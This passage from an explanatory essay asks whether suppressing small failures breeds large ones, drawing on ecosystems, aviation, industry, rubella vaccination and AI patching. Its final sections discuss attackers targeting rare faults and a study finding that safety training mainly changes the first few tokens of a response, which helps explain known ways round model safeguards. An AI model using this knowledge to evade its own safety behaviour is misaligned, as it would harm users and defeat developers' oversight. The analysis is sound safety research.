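The cautious design reduces the worst loss by 44% and raises the average loss by 6%. It also does almost as well as equal protection when the probabilities are wrong. Newman, Girvan and Farmer expected a benefit of this kind because the largest patches in a COLD forest are smaller, so a gap in a firebreak or an unexpected spark does less damage. They didn't test this conjecture. They also noted that caution could have greater drawbacks in other models, including Doyle and Carlson's.

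Their result shows that although a designer with a fixed budget can't protect fully against everything, the worst failures in a HOT design are much larger than they need to be, and reducing them may mean giving up little average yield. Carlson and Doyle had made a similar point, noting that engineers often back off from the highest possible yield to allow for flaws. People who design systems deliberately may therefore avoid the longest tails. Natural selection might not, if it favours only the highest average yield, although Newman, Girvan and Farmer think it could favour COLD designs over long periods.

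Caution helps only if the designer measures risk sensibly, and Value-at-Risk, the measure behind many banks' borrowing limits, can mislead. In the example, a designer who used it with a 1% threshold would minimise the loss that no more than 1% of faults exceed. The rarest fault makes up exactly 1%, so it doesn't count. The best design by this measure gives 0.5 to each of the other two faults and nothing to the rarest. The measured risk is then 2, but the worst loss is unlimited. If the rarest fault makes up 1.1% of faults instead, the measured risk of this design is unlimited too.

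*Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (2018) proves that this problem is general. Optimising for Value-at-Risk always produces a design whose losses jump exactly at the chosen probability, so a very small error in the model can greatly change the measured risk. A cautious designer needs a measure that also accounts for the size of rare losses.

### Bode's integral, where the trade-off is exact

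In the allocation model, designers face a trade-off because their budget is fixed, so a larger budget would ease it. Control engineers also face a trade-off, but they can't escape it by spending more.

A feedback controller, such as a thermostat or an autopilot, measures what a system is doing and corrects it. Engineers describe how well it works by its sensitivity S, the factor by which it multiplies a disturbance. S varies with the disturbance's frequency, which here means how fast it oscillates rather than how often failures happen. If S is 0.1 at some frequency, the controller reduces disturbances at that frequency to a tenth of their size, while an S of 2 means it doubles them.

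Hendrik Bode found that under certain conditions

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> ln|S(ω)| dω = 0

Here ω is the frequency. The logarithm is negative where the controller damps disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. The two areas must cancel, so a controller that damps some frequencies has to amplify others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place makes it rise somewhere else. The result requires that:

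- the system is linear, so that a disturbance twice as large has twice the effect, and its behaviour doesn't change over time
- the system is stable both with and without the controller
- the combined response of controller and system, L, falls at least as fast as the inverse square of the frequency when the frequency is high (in technical terms, L has at least two more poles than zeros)

For example, take L = k/(s + 1)<sup>2</sup>, where s is the imaginary number iω and k measures how strongly the controller reacts. The sensitivity is 1/(1 + L).

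| Strength k | Very slow disturbances reduced to | Frequencies damped | Greatest amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no control) | 100% | None | None |
| 9 | 10% | Below 2.3 | 1.8 times |
| 99 | 1% | Below 7.1 | 5.1 times |

Making the controller stronger reduces slow disturbances by another factor of ten, but the worst amplification rises from 1.8 to 5.1.

The trade-off depends on how quickly L falls as frequency rises. If L were k/(s + 1), which falls only as the inverse of the frequency, the controller would damp disturbances at every frequency. In real equipment L usually falls faster, because sensors and motors take time to respond. If the system is unstable without its controller, the integral is greater than zero, so amplification must exceed damping. The result covers only feedback, so an engineer can avoid the trade-off by removing a disturbance at its source, or by measuring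 it before it arrives and compensating in advance.

Bode's integral doesn't imply that control makes large failures more likely, because the amplified frequencies may contain hardly any disturbances. Suppose that k = 9, and that very slow disturbances account for 99% of the variance and disturbances at the worst frequency account for 1%. The controller then removes about 96% of the total variance. If the proportions are reversed, it more than triples the total. A good engineer puts the amplification where disturbances are rare, much as Carlson and Doyle's designer puts the large patches of trees where sparks are rare. Both systems are fragile if the disturbances change.

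### Steadier ecosystems that collapse sooner

Bode's result doesn't cover ecosystems, because they aren't linear. A lake may absorb pollution for years and then quickly turn green with algae. *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems* (Carpenter, Brock and colleagues, 2015) uses simulations to test whether managers who steady an ecosystem face a similar trade-off.

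One of their models represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, where phosphorus feeds the algae. In the model, the water stays clear if less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre enters the lake each year, and becomes permanently murky above 1.84 grams. A simulated sewage plant operator adjusts the plant's discharge slightly to counter recent shocks, so that water quality varies less from year to year. This reduces variations that last less than about six years but increases longer ones. The lake then turns murky at a lower level of pollution than it would without this control.

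They found the same pattern in two other models:

| Model | What the managers steady | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lake | Phosphorus entering the water | The lake leaves its clear state at a lower level of pollution |
| Fishery | Random shocks to the fish population, or the yearly catch | The population collapses at a lower rate of fishing |
| Dry grassland | The amount of grass, by controlling woody plants | Grass gives way to woodland with fewer cattle |

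Slow variations are more dangerous than fast ones because they give an ecosystem time to cross a threshold. If a lake receives extra phosphorus one year and less the next, the two largely cancel out. Several years of extra phosphorus in a row can add enough to the sediment to push the lake across the threshold.

A simple calculation shows how smoothing can produce such runs. Suppose a plant's discharge is above or below its target by an independent random amount each year. To avoid sudden changes, the manager carries half of each year's deviation over into the next year, where it is added to the new random amount. The typical change from one year to the next falls by 18%. But high years then tend to follow high years, and the average discharge over several decades varies about twice as much as it would without smoothing.

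In the lake model, and in the version of the fishery model where managers smooth only the shocks, the collapse comes entirely from this change in timing. Within the models, this supports the frequency reading well, because the managers change neither the intended pollution nor the intended rate of fishing. The evidence is less clear when managers steady the catch itself, because this also slightly increases the average catch, which would put the fish at risk by itself.

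The results may not apply to every ecosystem. Carpenter and colleagues chose three models that all have a threshold, and they describe this family of models as limited. Without a general theorem like Bode's for nonlinear systems, their simulations can't show that steadying an ecosystem always makes slow variations larger. *Should I stay or should I go?*, a study of how human foragers use land, found a related trade-off in its model between reducing variation and staying within safe limits. None of these studies compared real lakes or fisheries that managers had steadied with similar ones left alone.

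Carpenter and colleagues also tried the reverse policy in the fishery and the grassland, making slow variations smaller and accepting more change from year to year. The grass stayed abundant at every number of cattle they tested. They doubt managers would readily choose this policy, because people who depend on an ecosystem want a predictable supply, and the benefits may arrive long after the managers have left office.

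Steadying an ecosystem can also hide signs that it is approaching a threshold. As it gets closer, it usually recovers more slowly from shocks, so its natural variation grows, and ecologists use this as a warning sign. If managers suppress the variation, they may lose the warning while the risk is still increasing. They also learn less about how the ecosystem responds to different conditions.

Two irrigation systems that Carpenter and colleagues describe are closer to HOT. In the Goulburn–Broken catchment in Australia, farmers specialised in valuable crops and adapted well to the changes in weather and prices that affected them. Their farming also made the groundwater saltier, until the whole region was close to a threshold. Farmers in the Pumpa system in Nepal were well adapted to familiar changes in rainfall and river flow, but were vulnerable to long-term changes in climate and water management.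 Both are real cases of people coping well with familiar disturbances and badly with others, but neither shows that the farmers would have been safer with less protection against the familiar ones.

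## When removing small failures also removes large ones

Many small and large failures begin in the same way. If a plane turns onto the wrong runway, the crew may notice in time, or another plane may hit it. Anything that keeps planes off the wrong runway prevents both the near miss and the collision. By contrast, managers who keep a lake's conditions steady leave it exposed to a different kind of disturbance from the ones they suppress.

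Suppose pilots make N mistakes of a certain kind each year and a fraction q of them end in a crash, for a total of qN crashes. If nothing builds up between mistakes and q stays the same, preventing 90% of the mistakes also prevents 90% of the crashes. If the prevention only works in clear weather, when crews would usually have noticed the mistake anyway, q rises among the remaining mistakes and crashes fall by less than 90%, but they don't become more common.

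### Heinrich's ratio

The best-known version of this idea comes from H. W. Heinrich's *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). By his count, for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. One accident in 330 therefore caused a major injury, so q is about 0.3%. Many safety managers concluded that if they reduced minor accidents, serious ones would fall in proportion.

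The safety specialist Manuele calls this a myth. The ratio compares totals, so it can't show that minor and major accidents have the same causes. A clinic might see 300 colds for every heart attack, but curing colds wouldn't prevent heart attacks. To test Heinrich's idea, researchers have to check whether the two kinds of accident rise and fall together.

### Airline incidents and crashes

Flight Safety Foundation's *Risk Indicators and Their Link* argues that the events leading to a minor aviation accident often differ little from those leading to a disaster. If so, airlines with more minor trouble should also have more deaths.

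Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang tested this in Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). They measured the chance that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it. A crash that kills everyone on board counts as 1, and one that kills a fifth of the passengers counts as 0.2. The sum of these, divided by the number of flights, is the risk. They compared it with the rates of non-fatal events at major American airlines between January 1990 and March 1996:

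| Non-fatal events counted | Correlation with passengers' risk of death |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

These correlations are all negative, whereas a shared cause should produce positive ones. Airlines with more non-fatal events had, if anything, a slightly lower risk of death.

This isn't strong evidence against a shared cause, though. A correlation of −0.34 would need about 34 airlines to be statistically significant, and the United States had far fewer of this size. Deaths were also so rare that an airline's record depended heavily on luck. From 1987 to 1996, the long-established national airlines had 15 fatal accidents in 44.7 million flights. USAir's risk was about five times that of the others, but in the previous decade it had been about one-fifth of theirs. Barnett and Wang calculated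 that chance alone would produce a disparity this large 11% of the time. If most of the variation in death risk is luck, death risk can't correlate strongly even with its real causes.

Barnett and Wang conclude that minor incidents are a poor way to tell which airline is safest. They still think safety professionals should learn from every incident. Whether preventing minor incidents saves lives is a separate question.

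They also report that incidents and accidents per 100,000 flights doubled at major American airlines between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while passengers' risk of death fell by a factor of three. Airlines may simply have reported more incidents, so these figures don't establish that small failures protect against large ones. More reporting could itself have made flying safer by giving engineers more faults to fix before they caused a crash.

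Over a longer period, aviation accidents and deaths have fallen together. The International Air Transport Association counted one accident per 1.6 million flights in 2011, a 42% improvement since 2000. With one passenger death per 7.1 million travellers, 2011 was also the safest year on record at the time. Aviation is a good counterexample to any general rule that preventing accidents makes disasters more likely. It is weaker evidence that accidents and deaths share a cause, because some improvements, such as fire-retardant materials, reduce deaths without preventing accidents.

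### Injuries and deaths on building sites

The evidence against Heinrich looks stronger in Finland. In *Accidents and Fatal Accidents*, Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) compared fatal and non-fatal accidents at work from 1977 to 1991. In construction, the two moved in opposite directions, and the relationship was statistically significant. They concluded that their results supported the idea that different types of accident have different causes.

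The construction figures don't show that preventing minor injuries caused deaths, because economic conditions may have affected both the injury rate and the death rate. The death rate also rose when less building was going on. A builder who fears losing his job in a slump might not report a cut hand, whereas a death is much harder to leave out of the statistics. Saloniemi and Oksanen warn that the non-fatal figures depend partly on how people compile them.

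Employers can also change the figures without making work safer. ISHN's *Accidents just happen* reports that for 12 years American manufacturers had recorded more cases of workers moved to other or restricted duties than of workers staying at home. It attributes this partly to companies trying to contain medical costs and get injured people back to work quickly. An injury that once counted as lost time may now be recorded as a case of changed or restricted duties.

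The inverse pattern didn't prevent later progress either. *In the construction industry, significant results have been achieved* (Confederation of Finnish Construction Industries, 2015) reports a significant long-term fall in deaths, although 2015 was a bad year.

### Low injury rates at Texas City

Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, note that minor injuries have stopped falling in many industries, where large fatal accidents still sometimes come as a surprise. A well-known example is the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured more than 170.

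BP had greatly reduced its injury rates in the years before the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, found that the company had mistaken this for evidence that its refineries were safe from fires and explosions. The panel distinguished two kinds of hazard. Personal hazards, such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents, usually hurt one worker at a time. Process hazards, such as leaks, corrosion and excessive pressure, can release dangerous materials or energy and kill many people at once, and measures such as handrails and safety shoes don't prevent them.

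The total number of injuries can be misleading. Suppose a refinery has 500 slips and falls a year, which cause 5 fatal accidents per century, and 20 leaks a year, which cause 10 per century.

| Change | Minor events per year | Fatal accidents per century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 520 | 15 |
| Slips halve | 270 | 12.5 |
| Leaks halve | 510 | 10 |
| Slips halve, leaks rise by half | 280 | 17.5 |

Halving the leaks prevents twice as many fatal accidents as halving the slips, but reduces minor events by only 2%. In the last row, managers have moved inspectors from pipes to walkways. Minor events fall by 46%, while fatal accidents rise by 17%. Heinrich's reasoning works when slips and leaks are counted separately, but fails when managers add the two counts together.

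The last row may or may not describe BP. The panel said that BP had emphasised personal safety but not process safety, to which it had not always allocated enough resources. But the panel didn't have enough information to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects to cut costs, and it didn't investigate the cause of the explosion. It did find that people had responded to falling injury rates with false confidence.

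The panel also warned that after a long period without a process accident, "people can forget to be afraid" and let safety systems deteriorate. This is a reason to keep watching for leaks, but not to tolerate them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, called on BP to improve its incident reporting and use new indicators of safety.

### Rubella and partial vaccination

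Even when small and large failures have the same cause, preventing only some of them can make the large ones more common. Rubella is usually mild, but if a woman catches it early in pregnancy, her baby may die or be born with congenital rubella syndrome, which can damage the heart, eyes and hearing. The same virus causes the mild and severe outcomes, so vaccination ought to reduce both.

A mild infection in childhood leaves a girl immune. If vaccination makes the virus rarer without eliminating it, unvaccinated girls may reach adulthood without having caught it. The number of susceptible people can then build up, because fewer of them become immune through mild childhood infections.

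A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose people live 70 years on average, and each case would infect 7 others if everyone were susceptible. For rubella to persist at a steady level, each case must infect exactly one other, so one person in seven must be susceptible. Births add 1/70 of the population each year. Susceptible people leave by catching rubella, at a yearly rate λ, or by dying, at a rate of 1/70. Balancing the two gives

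(1/7) × (λ + 1/70) = 1/70

so λ is 6/70, and the average age at infection is 70/6, or 11.7 years (ignoring people who die of something else first).

If doctors vaccinate half of all infants, births add only half as many susceptible people. λ falls to 2.5/70 and the average age at infection rises to 28. One person in seven is still susceptible, but those people are older. The susceptible share falls below one in seven, and the virus dies out, only when coverage exceeds about 86%.

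An average age of 28 sounds disastrous for pregnant women, but half the population is now immune from infancy. The model gives these figures for women who live to at least 40:

| Infants vaccinated | Average age at infection | Women infected before 20 | Women infected between 20 and 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 82% | 14.8% |
| 20% | 15.2 | 59% | 15.7% |
| 50% | 28 | 26% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 64 | 8% | 5.9% |
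| Over 86% | – | 0 | 0 |

At 20% vaccine coverage, early infections fall by more than a quarter while infections at the most dangerous ages rise slightly. At 50%, both fall. The turning point depends on the model's assumptions. If everyone in the model lived to exactly 70, infections between 20 and 40 would not fall below their original level until coverage reached about 50%. Anderson and May estimated a threshold of 55% for England in 1983, according to *Modelling to inform rubella vaccine introduction* by Ferrari, Vynnycky and Winter.

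These figures are for the long run. In the first years after vaccination begins, rubella usually becomes rarer at every age, so a programme that will eventually backfire can look successful.

### The Greek epidemic of 1993

Partial rubella vaccination may have increased congenital rubella in Greece. Panagiotopoulos, Antoniadou and Valassi-Adam (1999), in *Increase in congenital rubella occurrence after immunisation in Greece*, reconstructed the history from published studies and official records. The vaccine became available around 1975, and doctors gave it to one-year-olds, at first mainly in private practice. Coverage stayed below 50% throughout the 1980s, and no policy ensured that teenagers and young women were protected.

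Among pregnant women studied in Athens, the share susceptible to rubella rose from 12% in 1971–75 to 24% in 1984–89 and 36% in 1990–91.

A major rubella epidemic followed in 1993. The average patient was 17, compared with 8.5 in the early 1960s, and 64% were at least 15. Greece recorded fewer cases overall than in 1983, but a higher rate among people aged 15 or over. Six to seven months later, the number of babies with congenital rubella syndrome rose. Doctors confirmed 25 cases, or 24.6 per 100,000 births, and at least seven of the babies died. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues think this was probably the largest epidemic of congenital rubella in Greece since 1950.

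This fits the frequency reading, because severe cases became more common per birth while the total number of infections was lower than in 1983. But estimates of how much worse 1993 was rely on poor records. Greece had no surveillance system for congenital rubella, and doctors may have missed many earlier cases.

Another reason for doubt is that the Greek rate was well below the usual rate during epidemics before vaccination, even if doctors found only half the cases. *Report from the World Health Organization's immunization and vaccines-related implementation research advisory committee* (Lambach, Silal and colleagues, 2024) puts that usual rate at 80 to 400 per 100,000 births. If earlier Greek epidemics had been typical, 1993 would have been an improvement. But Panagiotopoulos and colleagues argue that an epidemic comparable to 1993 would probably have left some trace in the medical literature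 or official records, and they report that a ministry investigation after the 1983 epidemic found no problem.

The shift to older patients and the rise in susceptible women are well documented, so partial vaccination very likely increased the danger to pregnant women. It is less certain that 1993 set a record. Lambach and colleagues say only that the effect "may have been observed" in Greece and Costa Rica.

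### The cost of too much caution

Fear of this effect shaped vaccination policy for more than two decades. From 2000, the World Health Organization recommended the rubella vaccine only for countries that could reach about 80% coverage. Countries below that level had to wait, and women there continued to catch rubella during pregnancy.

Newer estimates suggest that the threshold was too strict. In most of the African and Asian regions that Lambach and colleagues discuss, a case typically infects only two or three others in a fully susceptible population. Many people there already catch rubella as adults, so vaccination can't raise the age of infection as much. In the simple model, if each case infects three others, vaccinating just 20% of infants reduces the share of women infected between 20 and 40 from 25% to 18%.

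More detailed models mostly give similar results. For Nigeria, researchers estimated that the coverage needed to avoid an increase in congenital rubella ranged from 0 to 76% across states. Routine vaccination alone could still increase congenital rubella after ten or more years in the northern states, where the virus spreads more easily and fewer children get vaccines. Campaigns that also vaccinated older children removed this risk in every state.

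According to the Vaccine Impact Modelling Consortium, every scenario for introducing the vaccine in the remaining countries reduced congenital rubella over 30 years. The World Health Organization's advisers recommended dropping the 80% condition in September 2024.

Mild and severe rubella have fallen together worldwide. *Congenital Rubella Syndrome in the Post-Elimination Era* reports that recorded rubella cases fell by 81% between 2012 and 2022. *Vaccine impact* (Joi, 2026) reports that global vaccination coverage rose from 39% of children in 2012 to 73% in 2024, and that congenital rubella syndrome fell by an estimated 73.5% over the same period. The 73.5% figure comes from a model because many countries still don't count cases reliably.

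### Questions to ask before suppressing small failures

Whether suppression is likely to help or harm depends mainly on five questions:

| Question | What to check | Safer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does anything accumulate between failures? | Fuel, line loading, debt or susceptible people | No |
| Did the small failures release it? | The load before and after a small failure | No, or it now has another way out |
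| Does anyone respond to the calm? | Borrowing, building, dependence on the system and loss of skill | No |
| Do small and large failures share a cause? | How each kind of failure begins, one hazard at a time | Yes |
| Is suppression complete? | Whether failures can still start and spread | Yes, and it can stay that way |

No single answer is enough. Mild and severe rubella share a cause completely, yet partial vaccination can still backfire because susceptible people accumulate.

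Even complete suppression isn't always safe, because it may have to continue forever. If a country kept rubella out by closing its borders, for example, its people would grow up without immunity, and a single lapse could start a very large epidemic. Vaccination is safer because it prevents infections and also stops susceptible people from accumulating, much as prescribed burning stops fuel from accumulating in a dry forest.

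The questions also don't cover effort that managers divert from other work, as at the imaginary refinery, so a manager should ask what the people now preventing small failures were doing before.

When something does accumulate, it is best to measure it directly, because waiting for large failures takes too long. In Athens, the share of pregnant women who were susceptible had doubled by the late 1980s, several years before the epidemic, but Greece had no system for tracking it.

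## What the two theories predict for patching an AI system

Developers of AI systems suppress small failures by patching them. A patch is a change, such as extra training, a filter on requests or a new instruction to the model, that targets a known fault. Under both self-organized criticality (SOC) and highly optimized tolerance (HOT), a patch could make severe failures more likely, but the two theories differ on when and where those failures would appear.

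In *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature*, Marković and Gros (2013) say the two theories disagree because SOC attributes large failures to chance and HOT attributes them to the designer's priorities.

| | SOC | HOT |
|---|---|---|
| When harm appears | Slowly, as load builds up again | As soon as the new design is in use, though nobody may notice until a rare input arrives |
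| Where large failures start | Almost anywhere | At particular inputs that the designer thought unlikely |
| Whether small failures forecast large ones | They show roughly how often to expect them, until the policy changes | Poorly, because the large ones come from different inputs |
| Remedy | Change the feedback that adds load | Keep some protection for unlikely faults |

### Forecasting the next large failure

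In SOC, the record of small failures is little help in predicting when the next large one will come, but the load can be more useful. Orzechowski, Sienkiewicz and Fronczak (2026), in *Beyond global density in a stochastic sandpile*, tested this on the Manna model, a sandpile in which an unstable site sends two grains to randomly chosen neighbours. They compared the pile just before extreme avalanches with the pile at quiet moments. In a random pair with one of each, the pile just before an extreme avalanche holds more sand about 96% of the time.

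That is a strong signal, but extreme avalanches are so rare that it would still produce many false alarms. On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, an avalanche counted as extreme if it had more than about 220,000 topplings, which happened roughly once in every 382,000 grains. With a signal of this strength, an alarm could catch about 90% of these avalanches while being on about 10% of the time. It would be on for around 42,000 grains for each avalanche it caught, so the load can show when an extreme avalanche is more likely but not which grain will trigger it.

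The position of the sand matters too. When Orzechowski and colleagues compared only piles with the same number of grains, they could still tell the two kinds apart, mainly by how the sand was divided between the centre and the edges, where grains leave. *Avalanche prediction in Self-organized systems* (2008) similarly found detectable changes in structure before large avalanches in a two-dimensional pile where the position of every grain was known.

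Large avalanches are harder to predict in some other sandpiles. Shah (2025), in *Prediction of Large Events in Directed Sandpiles*, studied a pile in which sand only moves downwards. The amount of sand helped to predict large avalanches in small piles, but this benefit vanished as the pile grew. Knowing about a recent large avalanche helped at any size, because the avalanche had drained the sand nearby and made another in the same place less likely. Shah also notes that earlier researchers could predict large avalanches in the Manna model but apparently not in the original sandpile of Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld. So even if an AI system were self-organized critical, its operators couldn't assume that measuring the load would give them a useful warning.

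In HOT, the timing of a large failure depends on when the rare input arrives, so a month of ordinary use without failures gives little information about when a large one will happen.

### What can build up around a model

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds. If the developer keeps them fixed, handling requests doesn't change the model, so preventing one error can't alter the weights in a way that contributes to a later one. SOC can therefore apply only to the wider system, which includes the model's users, its permissions and any other models it works with.

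An AI agent's permissions could build up like stored load. Suppose a company gives an agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps, often using other software) access to one more computer system after each month without an incident, and withdraws all this access after an incident. If incidents happen every five months on average, the agent has access to about five systems when one occurs. A patch that makes incidents ten times rarer raises this to about 50, so each incident can do more damage. The remedy would be to change the feedback, for example by having permissions expire after a fixed time even if there has been no incident.

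SOC also requires failures to spread, and agents that work together can spread them. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an agent typically accepts another agent's flawed result without question, and the next agent builds on it. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes a related problem, in which each model's decision becomes an input for the others and the group's behaviour can reinforce itself. Neither process needs anything to accumulate between failures, so finding either in a group of agents wouldn't show that suppression had caused it.

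*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing companies' AI agents, nevertheless uses SOC to explain why connected systems drift towards a state where small disturbances trigger avalanches of all sizes. But this claim is borrowed from physics, and agents would drift this way only if load or connections kept building up until failures removed them.

Song and Cai (2026), in *World Model Science*, went further and looked for signs of SOC in agents working on long tasks. At each step, they compared the state of the task implied by the agent's actions with its true state. They defined an error avalanche as a run of steps on which the mismatch stayed above a threshold. The results were mixed:

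- In a puzzle of 64 steps, pressure that the researchers added predicted very accurately whether the agent would collapse (0.979 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).
- In simulated retail tasks, pressure that arose naturally was a weak predictor of later errors (0.616), and the difficulty of the task predicted them about as well.
- Errors in the retail tasks came in clusters, but a pure power law fitted the avalanche sizes less well than distributions with a lighter tail.

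Song and Cai conclude that the evidence doesn't support a universal or sharply defined critical regime. Some of their supporting evidence is also weaker than it looks. The largest avalanches grew with task length, but partly because an avalanche can't last longer than its task. SOC could explain a patch that backfires only if load builds up over weeks of use, and measurements within single tasks can't show whether it does.

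A test of general assistants gave good reason not to rely on visible errors, because agents often took valid steps after losing track of the task as a whole. The gap between the validity of their steps and the accuracy of their picture of the task was widest when they drew intermediate conclusions. At least 86% of those steps were valid, but the agents' picture of the task scored no more than 0.14 out of 1 for accuracy. A patch that removed the remaining invalid steps would make such an agent look better without necessarily making its conclusions more accurate.

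### Patching the model itself

HOT can apply to the trained model because it doesn't require anything to accumulate. Suppose a developer has limited time for training and testing, and moves some of it from rare faults to the common ones that users complain about. As in the allocation model, minor errors become rarer and the rare faults become more damaging, and this change is complete when the patched model is released.

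Carlson and Doyle wrote about networks, software and living things, so applying HOT to AI models is an inference. The inference holds only if fixing one fault reduces protection against another. Extra training changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so it could have side effects even if the developer spends no less on anything else. But it could also teach the model something general, such as checking its calculations, which would reduce both minor and severe errors. A filter that blocks certain requests doesn't change the weights, so it can make the model worse elsewhere only indirectly, for example if the developer tests the model less because of the filter.

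HOT is more worrying when someone is looking for weak points, because an attacker can choose the rare inputs every time. In the earlier example with three faults, an attacker who always triggered the rarest one would cause more than four times as much loss under the optimised design as under equal protection. A developer who sets priorities by how often ordinary users report a fault could therefore get few reports and still have a model that is easy to attack.

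New uses can also make rare inputs common. Marković and Gros note that a HOT system can stay close to its best design if conditions change slowly enough for it to keep adapting. Developers adapt a model when they patch it using last month's error reports, but they may fall behind if users start giving it new kinds of tasks. A successful patch could encourage users to try such tasks.

The remedy is to reserve some training and testing for unlikely but severe faults, even when complaints about minor ones accumulate. This caution had little downside in the forest model of Newman and colleagues, but the downside for an AI model could be quite different.

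It may also be unclear who should provide this protection. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) replaces HOT's single designer with many players, each acting in its own interest. AI systems often resemble this version more closely, because one company trains the model, another builds a product with it and a third uses the product. If each company guards only against its own losses, all of them may do too little to protect against severe failures that mainly harm outsiders.

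### An illustration: users who delegate more after a patch

In an invented example, an AI system makes a minor error in 1 of every 100 tasks and a severe error in 1 of every 100,000. Its users add tasks until they see 10 minor errors a week, the most they will tolerate. At that point they give it 1,000 tasks a week, and it makes 0.01 severe errors a week, or about one every two years.

A patch then makes minor errors ten times rarer but doesn't change how often severe ones occur per task. Users now give the system 10,000 tasks a week before they see 10 minor errors, so severe errors rise to 0.1 a week, or one every ten weeks. The table compares this with other patches, and with users who keep to 1,000 tasks a week.

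| Effect of the patch on errors per task | Tasks a week if users respond | Severe errors a week if users respond | Severe errors a week if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Minor errors fall tenfold | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Minor and severe errors both fall tenfold | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Minor errors fall tenfold, severe errors double | 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

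If m is the rate of minor errors per task and s is the rate of severe ones, users who respond fully give the system 10/m tasks a week. The number of severe errors a week is then

10 × s/m

Any patch that reduces minor errors by a larger factor than severe ones will increase the number of severe errors a week, even if it makes every task safer, because only the ratio of the two rates matters. The last row adds a HOT effect, in which the patch makes severe errors more likely on each task. The two effects multiply, so severe errors become 20 times as frequent.

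The second row fits the frequency reading because severe errors happen more often. But that doesn't show that the patch was a mistake, because the system also does 9,000 more tasks a week. If people used to do those tasks and made a severe error in 1 of every 50,000, handing over the work would reduce the combined total from 0.19 severe errors a week to 0.1.

The example isn't a case of SOC either, although its feedback resembles OPA's. The severe errors are independent of each other, with no cascades and no critical point. Users' behaviour alone can raise the number of severe errors, so an increase after a patch wouldn't be enough to support SOC.

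### Observations that would separate the explanations

| After the patch | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| Severe errors rise at once on a fixed set of unusual tasks | HOT |
| Severe errors per task stay the same, but the number a week rises as people use the system more | Users' response |
| Load builds up between failures, and the system keeps returning to a state where cascades of all sizes occur | SOC |
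| Minor and severe errors both fall, per task and per week | A shared cause |
| Severe errors make up a larger share of all errors but are no more frequent | Selection effect |

A company could test the first two explanations with one experiment. It would give the patched model to some teams and the old one to others, and limit half the teams in each group to their previous number and mix of tasks. The two models should differ only in the patch, because a new release usually brings many other changes. Among the limited teams, any difference in severe errors would come from the patch itself. If severe errors rose with the patch only among the unrestricted teams, the cause would be how people used the model.

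The experiment would need to be large. At 1 severe error in 100,000 tasks, a million tasks would produce about 10 severe errors. If the patch doubled the rate, they would produce about 20, but even if the rate hadn't changed, chance would produce 16 or more about one time in 20. Tests that concentrate on unusual inputs could find a HOT effect with far fewer tasks, provided the testers think of the right inputs. These tests couldn't detect an effect that comes from users or from load building up, because such effects appear only when people use the system for long enough to change what they do with it.

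## Whether safety-trained language models become more fragile elsewhere

Developers give language models safety training so that they refuse harmful requests, avoid deceiving people and follow their instructions. Most of this training targets known faults. If highly optimized tolerance (HOT) applies here, the training should make a model worse than it was before on some inputs that the training didn't cover. If the model is only as weak on those inputs as it was before, the training didn't cause the weakness.

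Suppose testers send a model 1,000 ordinary harmful requests and 100 unusual ones, and count how many it answers.

| | Ordinary requests answered | Unusual requests answered | Unusual share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 600 | 40 | 6% |
| After, weakness left in place | 10 | 40 | 80% |
| After, HOT fragility | 10 | 55 | 85% |
| After, shared cause | 10 | 15 | 60% |

Unusual requests make up most of the remaining failures in every case, again because of the selection effect. Only an increase from 40 would be evidence for HOT.

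Safety training can hardly make a model more dangerous if the model had almost no protection to begin with. HOT is a more realistic worry when a developer patches a model that already has some protection.

### Safety training that mainly changes the opening words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with their safety-trained versions on 330 harmful instructions. A token is a word or part of a word, and a language model writes one token at a time. For the models without safety training, the researchers also tried starting responses with a refusal phrase, such as "I cannot", and letting the models continue.

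| Harmful responses | Untrained | Untrained, starting with a refusal phrase | Safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 2.1% to 16.4% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 1.0% to 14.1% | 2.1% |

Even a language model without safety training usually keeps refusing once its response begins with a refusal, probably because refusals continue that way in the text it learned from. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the first few words of its responses.

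The trained models seem to have learned this shortcut. Llama-2's safety-trained version began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. Qi and colleagues measured how much training had changed the probability of each token in a harmful answer, and found much larger changes for the first few tokens than for later ones.

They suggest two reasons. People who write example responses rarely start to help with a harmful request and then refuse. And when a model learns from rewards for its own responses, it soon refuses from the first word, so it gets almost none of the feedback that would improve what it writes after a bad start, much as preventing small blackouts in OPA hid which lines needed upgrading.

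This study uses the right kind of baseline, models without safety training, and finds a weakness that the training didn't remove. Once a harmful answer has begun, the trained model behaves much like the untrained one. Qi and colleagues argue that this helps explain several known ways of getting past a model's safeguards. But the untrained models already gave harmful responses to most of the instructions, so training had little room to make them worse. A study of later patches would be a better test of HOT.

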